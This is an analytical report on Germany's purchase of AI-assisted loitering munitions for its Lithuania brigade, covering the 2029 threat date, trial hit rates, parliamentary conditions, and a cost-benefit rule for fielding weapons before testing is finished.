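*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) seems to describe the outcome fairly accurately. The experts can keep working on a text, which is a little better than nothing for supporters of a treaty. But the drafting will last beyond 2027, when the Pentagon's drone group is due to deliver its weapons. Any rules from Geneva will therefore apply to weapons that armies already own, which governments tend to resist giving up.

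The states that want a treaty could negotiate one in a forum where Russia has no veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

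## Germany's 2029 date and its attack drones

In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved the army's first loitering munitions, but required them to pass their tests before the defence ministry buys them in quantity. The ministry wants them quickly. They will go first to a German brigade in Lithuania that has to be fully operational by the end of 2027, and German officials say Russia could be able to attack NATO by 2029.

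### How a range became a year

In November 2023 analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a Berlin think tank, estimated that Russia would need six to ten years to rebuild its army once heavy fighting in Ukraine stopped. In January 2024 Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, told the newspaper Tagesspiegel that his experts thought an attack could become possible in five to eight years, between 2029 and 2032. In June 2024 he told the Bundestag that Germany had to be fit for war by 2029, the earliest year in that range. Choosing the earliest year is sensible for a minister preparing an army, but the later years soon dropped out of the public debate.

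Other officials spoke more about Russia's capabilities than its plans. In October 2024 Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said Russian forces would probably be capable of attacking NATO by the end of the decade at the latest. General Carsten Breuer, the chief of defence, told the BBC in 2025 that analysts pointed to 2029, but that he could not rule out an earlier attack. Lieutenant General Alexander Sollfrank, who led the German military's operations command, told Reuters that November that Russia could mount a large attack by 2029 if it kept arming, and a small one at any time.

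The European Union's target date is a year later than Germany's. Its Readiness 2030 plan, which the European Commission published in March 2025, aims to give Europe by 2030 forces strong enough to deter an attack. The plan could raise up to €800 billion, including €150 billion in EU loans, with most of the rest coming from looser limits on national borrowing. The date is a target for having those forces ready rather than a forecast of war, though Commission officials defended it by citing warnings from intelligence agencies. Germany is paying for its attack drones from its own budget, so the European plan did not set their delivery dates.

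Denmark's intelligence service had given one such warning in February 2025. It thought Russia could be ready for a large war in Europe about five years after the war in Ukraine ended or froze, but its estimate did not account for any NATO rearmament. If Europe rearms and Russia does not attack, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or rearmament deterred Russia.

### Who disputes it

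Moscow denies any aggressive intentions and accuses NATO of stoking tensions by expanding, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). Some Western critics also think the danger is exaggerated. A 2024 study for Greenpeace found that NATO's conventional forces outmatched Russia's even without the Americans. In June 2025 a group from Pistorius's own party, the Social Democrats, criticised what they called alarmist military rhetoric. That December, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that Russia lacked the strength to conquer Ukraine, let alone Europe.

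These are good reasons to doubt that Russia could win a long war against NATO, but they are less reassuring for the Baltic states, where Russia might outnumber the defenders for the first few days. Critics on the other side object that a date encourages complacency. Martin Jäger, Kahl's successor, told lawmakers in October 2025 that Germany must not sit back and assume that no attack would come before 2029.

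### Three firms for one brigade

Pistorius promised Lithuania a brigade in 2023, before he began citing 2029 as the threat date, and the first drones are due when that brigade needs them. The 2029 date fits the schedule for later units better. The army plans one battery of medium-range loitering munitions in 2027 and five more by 2029, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*.

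Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions* reported that the army bought test drones from two young companies, Helsing and Stark, in April 2025. Rheinmetall, the country's largest arms maker, missed the first contracts because it had no working demonstrator, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site. It won its own contract in April 2026. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the planned quantities for Helsing and Stark, and DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* gives Rheinmetall's original ceiling.

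| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus | Rheinmetall FV-014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | February 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| First batch | About €270 million | About €270 million | About €300 million |
| Drones in first batch | 4,300 | 2,200 | Not announced |
| Ceiling the ministry first proposed | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion | €2.4 billion |

If the money bought only drones, an HX-2 would cost about €63,000 and a Virtus about €123,000. The Virtus is larger, takes off vertically and can return if it finds no target. According to Stark (2026), it has a range of more than 130 kilometres and can fly for up to 90 minutes.

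Without an operator, these drones can fly to an area, circle, search it with their sensors and use AI to propose targets, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026). An operator then approves a target, and the drone locks on and dives. Because a person approves each target, the American directive would probably class the drones as semi-autonomous. But a drone that can find and follow a tank already has most of what it would need to attack without approval. The approval requirement may therefore depend more on German rules and software configuration than on any technical limit.

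### Hits and misses

The published results differ widely.

| Trial or use | Drone | Launched | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British exercise in Kenya, 2025 | Virtus | 2 | 0 |
| German trial at Munster, October 2025 | Virtus | 2 | 0 |
| German trial at Munster, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 | 17 |
| Combat in Ukraine | HX-2 | 14 | 5 |
| US Army trial in Lithuania, 2026 | HX-2 | 17 | 15 |

Stark took four drones to Kenya but launched only two, and one drone's battery apparently caught fire, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. At Munster, a Virtus missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). The Munster figures were leaked, and the army would not discuss them at the time.

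Stark did not apologise and replied, "we have crashed a hundred times", offering this as proof that it tests hard, according to The Spectator Australia. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes a statement in which the company described its method as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration".

In December 2025 Breuer said that both the HX-2 and the Virtus had a hit probability above 90% in recent tests. The army said every maker taking part had scored direct hits. If the Virtus had had a 90% hit probability in October, and each launch was independent, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000. Stark must have fixed something by December, or the tests had become easier. Kohanets and Frolova don't report how many launches the December figure is based on, so it is hard to say which.

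The HX-2's 17 hits in 17 launches are better evidence. They imply a hit rate of at least 87% in those conditions, at 90% confidence, by the formula for runs without a failure. The American trial added jamming. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* describes the two failures in that trial as near misses.

The low figure from Ukraine appears in The Jerusalem Post, which attributes it to Politico. Helsing disputes that account, saying that a unit that tested the HX-2 at the front asked for more than 1,000 more and that the drone hit close to 100% of its targets in military trials, according to Militarnyi, citing *WELT*. The German versions of both drones also differ from those sent to Ukraine, so results there, good or bad, don't directly predict how the German versions will perform.

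The German army apparently counts on a hit rate of at least 25% in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), so its planners seem not to expect results like those at Munster in a war. At that rate, a crew would need about eight drones for a 90% chance of hitting one target, and the 6,500 drones planned from Helsing and Stark would make about 1,600 hits. That could still be worth the money against tanks, but nearly 5,000 drones would miss, be shot down or lose their way, many of them over the territory of the ally they were defending.

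### What parliament approved

The budget committee approved the Helsing and Stark contracts on 25 February 2026 but capped each firm's total at €1 billion, which lowered the combined ceiling from about €4.3 billion to €2 billion. The ministry must report on progress and get new approval to exceed the cap. The lawmakers wrote that without parliamentary control there was "a risk of billions in de facto budget commitments". The cap was therefore meant to protect the budget, but it also gives lawmakers a chance to ask how well the drones work.

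The government can cancel a manufacturer's contract if the manufacturer fails its qualification tests, and it does not have to buy the optional quantities, according to osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones*. Rheinmetall's contract gives the government a similar right to withdraw.

The Bundestag's strictest condition is that the ministry may buy production drones only after they qualify. This attracted little attention in February, when reports described thousands of drones as ordered. Firm orders in November still covered only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which cites the German defence outlet hartpunkt. Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) reports that Stark was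 describing its deal in September as a €2.9 billion framework. That figure matches the ceiling before lawmakers cut it.

### What the acceleration law leaves alone

In January 2026 the Bundestag also passed a law to speed up military purchases, replacing a narrower one from 2022. It mainly shortens the process before a contract is signed. Officials no longer have to split large orders into lots so that smaller firms can bid, they can pay suppliers in advance more easily, and a losing bidder's appeal is less likely to delay the contract. The law runs until the end of 2035, well past the 2029 threat date.

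It leaves technical qualification in place, and every defence contract above €25 million still goes to the budget committee, which used that review to set its conditions on the drones. The Bundestag's agenda marks the ministry's paper on one of these contracts as restricted, so the public cannot read the standards the drones have to meet.

The legal review requirement also stays in place, because an ordinary German statute cannot release the country from Additional Protocol I. The defence ministry's own lawyers lead the reviews under a ministry regulation, and the ministry does not normally publish the results.

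The contracts save time after signature by letting development, testing, qualification and preparation for service run partly in parallel, according to an army statement published in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). The army says it is not waiving any required proof of safety, function or effect. This concurrency is fairly cautious, because the Bundestag's condition keeps mass purchases out of the overlap.

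### How far the drones had got

In late October 2026 Pistorius said both drones were weeks from technical qualification, according to Großwald's *HX-2 and Virtus Loitering Munitions Weeks From Qualification* (2026). The Virtus had passed its tests with live warheads at the end of August, and the HX-2 passed in mid-November at Meppen, the army's weapons test centre. These tests checked whether the drones hit their targets and whether the warheads went off properly. The army did not say how many it had fired. On 19 November the overall qualification was still under way, and Rheinmetall's drone was to follow later.

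On 22 November, at a training ground near the Belarusian border, troops watched Helsing and Stark drones carrying inert warheads hit tanks. According to Linnemann (2026), in *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition*, the wider exercise was due to involve around 3,800 soldiers from eight NATO countries, 700 drones and electronic warfare. Days earlier, German soldiers had tried Clarity, Helsing's software for analysing sensor data and recommending action. If the army uses Clarity to find targets for Helsing's HX-2 drones, one company's software could shape both the choice of target and the attack.

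The army still planned to receive its first deliveries for training before the end of 2026 and to equip the brigade from 2027. Rheinmetall (2026) expects to begin deliveries in the first half of 2027. Stark has up to two years after qualification to deliver its full batch, so if its drone qualified around the end of 2026, the full batch might not arrive until the end of 2028. If a drone failed a test now, there would still be time to fix it before 2029, but probably not before the brigade's own deadline.

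### Whether rivalry protected quality

The ministry hired three makers partly in case one of them never reached production. That makes the right to cancel more believable, because officials can drop one maker and still have a chance of meeting the date. With a single supplier, rejecting a bad drone in early 2027 would have left the brigade with nothing, so officials would have been under heavy pressure to pass it.

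The first contracts were less demanding. Helsing and Stark received the same amount four months after Helsing had hit all 17 of its targets and Stark had missed all four of its own. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead budget negotiator on defence, told Defense News, "We want to treat everybody equally". The December tests may have justified a second chance for Stark, and Rheinmetall deserved one if its drone had improved. But equal treatment gives a firm little reward for being ahead. The stronger check was the rule against buying production drones before qualification. That rule would also work with one supplier, though officials might find it harder to enforce.

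With three suppliers, a brigade of 5,000 also needs three sets of training, spare parts and software updates. A contest judged on hits can miss how often the software proposes a wrong target, such as a farm vehicle misidentified as a tank, and how often a hurried operator approves one. None of the published trials gives either rate.

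## When fielding early is worth the risk

Suppose testers need another six months with one of Germany's new drones, but the brigade in Lithuania wants it now. Leaving aside parliament's conditions, whether the army should field it early depends on how likely war is in those six months and how much damage an undiscovered fault could do. A simple rule for comparing the two, applied to invented but plausible numbers, supports more testing when the risk of war is spread over several years, and early fielding when officials put the same risk on a single date.

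### The rule

Let p be the chance that war breaks out during the months testing would take, and B the benefit of having a working weapon if it does. Let q be the chance that the weapon has a serious defect that testing would have caught, and H the average harm such a defect would do. Fielding early pays if

pB > qH

B is calculated as if the weapon works, so H must include everything lost to a defect, including the benefit that a dud fails to deliver. Reducing B to allow for duds as well would count them twice. When a war is already under way, as it was when the Pentagon bought MRAP trucks for Iraq, p is 1 and the case for speed is strongest.

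The rule leaves out defects that the tests would miss, because the weapon has those whether or not the army waits. This omission matters for software whose behavior is hard to predict from tests. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, such as that a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. All eight hold less well for AI agents. For such software, q may be low only because more tests of the same kind would find little. The army would then gain little by waiting, but the software could still be too dangerous to field at all.

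### What a date does to the answer

Suppose a working drone force would be worth 100 points in a war, and the remaining tests take six months. There is a 10% chance of a serious defect, which would cause an average loss of 50 points through accidents and refits, whether or not war comes. The expected loss from a defect, qH, is therefore 5 points.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of war over the next five years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance of war in any six months is about 2%, so pB is 2 and the army should finish testing. If officials instead assign the whole 20% to one date that falls before testing ends, pB is 20 and the army should field the drones at once. As with the 2027 date for Taiwan, naming a date leaves the total risk unchanged but makes delay look far more harmful, in this example by a factor of ten.

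| Assumption | pB | qH | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spread evenly over five years | 2 | 5 | Test first |
| All the risk on one date, during the tests | 20 | 5 | Field early |
| One-in-six chance that the date is right, otherwise even risk | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| Even risk, but users find faults in a quarter of the time | 2 | 1.25 | Field early |
| All the risk on one date, but a shared fault does ten times the harm | 20 | 50 | Test first |

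If war comes a year after the expected date, the tested drones will have arrived in time, and the army will have risked a defect for nothing. But with these numbers, even a one-in-six chance that the date is right makes early fielding as good as waiting.

Finding faults sooner helps if harm builds up over time. If users find a defect in a quarter of the time and engineers can fix it, H falls from 50 to 12.5. This advantage is much larger for a reconnaissance drone that flies every day than for an attack drone that stays in storage until a war.

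The example also assumes that defects do harm in peacetime as well as in combat, but some do harm only in combat. If we call that harm W, then H is p times W, and the p on each side cancels. Early fielding is then worth the risk whenever B is greater than qW, regardless of the threat date. With a 10% chance of a defect, waiting would be better only if W were more than 1,000 points, ten times the value of a working drone force.

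That result supports fielding weapons quickly, but it depends on testers continuing their work after the weapon enters service and the army fixing what they find. If testing stops at fielding, the defect will still be in the stockpile if war comes in the third or fourth year. The result also depends on W being modest. With a simple dud, the army loses only the benefit the weapon should have provided, unless commanders gave up something better for it or built a plan around it. A drone that attacks friendly troops can do far more harm.

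### Thousands of copies of one fault

If 5,000 drones each have an independent 1% chance of a bad motor, about 50 will fail, and almost never more than 75. If there is instead a 1% chance that a software fault disables every drone, the average number of failures is still 50, but either none fail or all 5,000 do. A commander can work around 50 missing drones, but may have nothing to replace 5,000. H is therefore larger for the shared software fault.

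GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) predicts that AI weapons will have the same kinds of hidden failure as self-driving cars, and calls for rigorous testing instead of outright bans. One advantage of shared software is that engineers can fix every copy with one update, provided they find the fault before the enemy does.

An army can also field a few weapons early and wait to field the rest. Suppose the first tenth of the drones would provide 30% of the benefit, because commanders would send them where they were needed most, but would carry only a tenth of the harm, because the risk is spread evenly. Then pB for that batch is 0.6 and qH is 0.5, so the batch is worth fielding even though the full order is not.

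### Speed as deterrence

So far B counts only if there is a war, but the usual argument for speed is that new weapons can prevent one. The Belfer Center quotes Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator, saying that China's leaders should wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day".

Even a tiny deterrent effect could outweigh everything else in the example. If a war counts as a loss of 10,000 points, reducing the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 10 points, twice the expected harm from a defect. Raising the chance by the same amount would lose 10 points. The Belfer analysts support Replicator but expect it to worsen a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in response. They think an arms race in autonomous weapons could favour China, which can build drones more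 cheaply. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the deterrence argument is hard to settle with the rule, but it is too important to leave out.

Deterrence also requires the other side to believe that the weapons work and that someone would use them. The Belfer analysts consider a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and they doubt that American leaders would risk escalation by using fully autonomous weapons in one. They also warn that commanders may lack confidence in these weapons without detailed plans for using them. An enemy who sees drones fail in exercises may be less deterred. A defect the enemy doesn't know about would leave deterrence intact but could mislead the owner's planners, as the faulty Polaris warheads did.

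### Slow adoption as a danger

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who studies how militaries take up new technology, thinks the United States is in more danger of adopting AI too slowly than too quickly. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2025, he and Radha Iyengar Plumb call adoption at scale the critical next step. They object to moving the Pentagon's AI office under its research office, arguing that this would add bureaucracy and suggest to the military that AI was not ready. Plumb used to run the AI office, so she was partly defending her old organisation.

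Horowitz has also explained why B could be large. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he calls a drone's ability to finish its attack after losing its link "an absolute necessity" for armies that face heavy jamming.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would be about five times as many drones arriving, although Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds that the strikes remain imprecise. Waiting a year for such an improvement during a war would do an army serious harm.

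But a weapon helps only if it is used. A defence official told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update had already reached the fleet, so faster fielding would not have helped, though better evidence that it worked might have. Steckler argues that equipment fielded before it is ready tends to go unused or to put soldiers and their missions at risk.

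Like other complaints about Pentagon rules, Horowitz's argument is a better case for cutting paperwork than for cutting trials that would give commanders a reason to trust the weapon.

### Whether competition makes everyone less careful

Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. Arms races involve military budgets growing by 10% a year or more, and the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. That part of the argument is much weaker now, because the Pentagon's 2027 request for its drone group alone was 11 times that $5 billion, although Congress has so far shown little interest in funding all of it.

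Scharre's warning about safety applies whatever the budget. If each side believes the other is about to field a new weapon, each has a reason to skip tests. In the rule's terms, both raise their estimates of p or B and accept a higher qH. Both may end up with less reliable weapons, without either gaining an advantage. An accident could also worsen a crisis. If a serious defect had a 1% chance of starting the 10,000-point war in the example, H would rise from 50 to 150.

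Militaries have their own reasons to want weapons that work, as Scharre acknowledges. They often build equipment to withstand harsher conditions than civilian products, even if this makes it heavier or harder to use. But they also accept accidents that few other organisations would. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

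Scharre's clearest example of a deadline contributing to deaths is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward. Congress's auditors found that schedule pressure led the programme to fly only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed after entering this condition, killing 19 people. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. The pressure came from the budget, not from a rival or a predicted war, so ending an arms race would not have removed it.

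*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) puts more blame on companies. It argues that AI firms and some AI safety groups have used talk of an arms race and speculative existential threats to replace established safety standards with vaguer ones that make military adoption easier. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That is consistent with the paper's concern, but the government chose this strategy itself.

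### What research finds about haste

The largest body of evidence on time pressure comes from software. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, screened 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did it less well. The review does not give one figure for the size of either effect, and some studies conflict. Knowledge seems to matter, because in one accounting study time pressure improved the work of professionals and worsened that of students. This suggests that a deadline is more dangerous for a team building its first autonomous weapon than for one making its tenth rocket motor.

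Kuutila and colleagues also found that time pressure usually came from bad cost estimates. Managers promise too much, which leaves too little time for the people who check quality at the end.

Medicine provides a closer parallel to a safety review with a deadline. Congress set the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and a study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that many approvals came just before the deadline (Harvard Gazette, 2008). According to MM+M, a trade magazine, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others (six or seven).

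Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But difficult applications may take longer to review, and would then cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA disputed the findings with its own statistics. The study is good evidence that approvals made just before a deadline should be re-examined, but weaker evidence that the deadline caused the problems.

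The best-known statistics for weapons are about concurrency. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) examined 14 major weapons developed in the 1970s and measured how much of each weapon's initial operational testing was due to finish after production had begun.

| Planned concurrency | Programmes | Average unit cost, as a share of the plan | Average delay, as a share of planned length |
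|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288% | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 193% | 59% |

One weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, accounts for most of the apparent cost of concurrency. Without it, the average for the high-concurrency group falls to 208%. Across all 14 programmes, concurrency explained about 14% of the variation in cost growth and a couple of percent of the variation in delays. With so few programmes, a relationship that weak could easily be due to chance.

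But the study probably understates the danger, because it included only weapons that eventually went into service. That left out the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after buying 146 of them. Glass discusses that failure separately, along with the B-1B bomber. To close a supposed "window" of vulnerability to the Soviet Union, the government approved production of the B-1B about three years before its developmental tests were due to end. Serious problems with its system for jamming Soviet radars emerged several years later. Glass thought concurrency might have caused some of them or made them worse.

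Other concurrent programmes, including Polaris and the Minuteman and Pershing I missiles, had reputations as successes. Pershing I went into production more than two years before field testing began and still met its main goals without much delay or extra cost. But all these figures measure money and time, and do not show how often weapons from concurrent programmes failed in use, which is needed to estimate q.

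### How much delay comes from testing

Skipping tests speeds up a programme only if the tests were holding it up. In 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer and its chief tester jointly reported on 40 programmes with significant delays. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), problems found in testing caused some of the delay in 37 of them. Those problems caused much longer delays than testing itself did.

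The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) later extended the study to 115 programmes that had been delayed by at least six months. Its *FY 2014 Annual Report* gives the causes of the delays, and most programmes had more than one.

| Cause that contributed to the delay | Programmes, of 115 |
|---|---|
| Faults found in testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 |
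| Trouble carrying out the tests | 26 |

Trouble carrying out the tests was never the only cause of a delay. The test office concluded that fixing weapons, not testing them, delays programmes. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its statistics don't fully support its claim that faults found in testing significantly affected the length of delays. The p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one found if none existed) was 0.11 for faults found in operational tests, just above the 0.10 the office used as a guide, and more than 0.30 for those found in developmental tests. Manufacturing, software and similar problems had the clearest link to the length of delays, with a p-value of 0.001.

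The study also measured how far programmes fell behind their plans. If a plan allowed two years for testing and the tests took two years, that counted as no delay, even though troops waited two years. It therefore cannot show how much sooner a weapon would have arrived with fewer planned tests.

A delay listed in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) does not always mean that troops had to wait for the weapon. The longest delay in the study's supporting programme tables, 15 years for the PAC-3 Patriot missile, was to the decision on full production. The Army kept buying missiles two years' worth at a time, and crews used them in Iraq in 2003. The Reaper drone's production decision slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

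The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, broadly agrees with the testers. Its *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that the test office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and time. In December 2025 the GAO compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine", because it often reveals that a programme's original promises were unrealistic. The GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in a similar group in 2019, although the Pentagon had rewritten its rules in the meantime to emphasise speed.

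These are mostly large programmes, and cheap drones may be different. Steckler's study deals with drones directly and sorts the obstacles to adopting them into eight groups:

- technical problems
- military culture
- bureaucracy
- politics
- industrial capacity
- testing
- fitting new weapons into existing units
- human oversight of missions

Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main reason for its disappointing results. For example, the services insisted on using existing contracts, and one office managed the Switchblade's aircraft while another managed its munition. Steckler blames limited early testing for the Switchblade's trouble with jamming in Ukraine, so more testing might have made it a more useful weapon.

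The study does not measure how many months each obstacle adds, and it includes evidence that testing and approval can take a long time. Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a weapon goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That option keeps H low for a cheap piloted drone, especially when many others are available. Steckler does not think the same approach would suit more autonomous weapons, and wants the Pentagon to expand its testing capacity.

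More testing capacity would also reduce delay. Of the 26 programmes in the 2014 study that had trouble carrying out tests, 16 belonged to the Navy, and their trouble was often that ships or targets were not available. Steckler recommends ranges where units can routinely fly and crash drones, and staff whose job is to attack the software as an enemy would. In the example, if extra ranges and targets cut the same tests from six months to two, the chance of war during testing would fall from 2% to about 0.7%, and the army would still find the defect.
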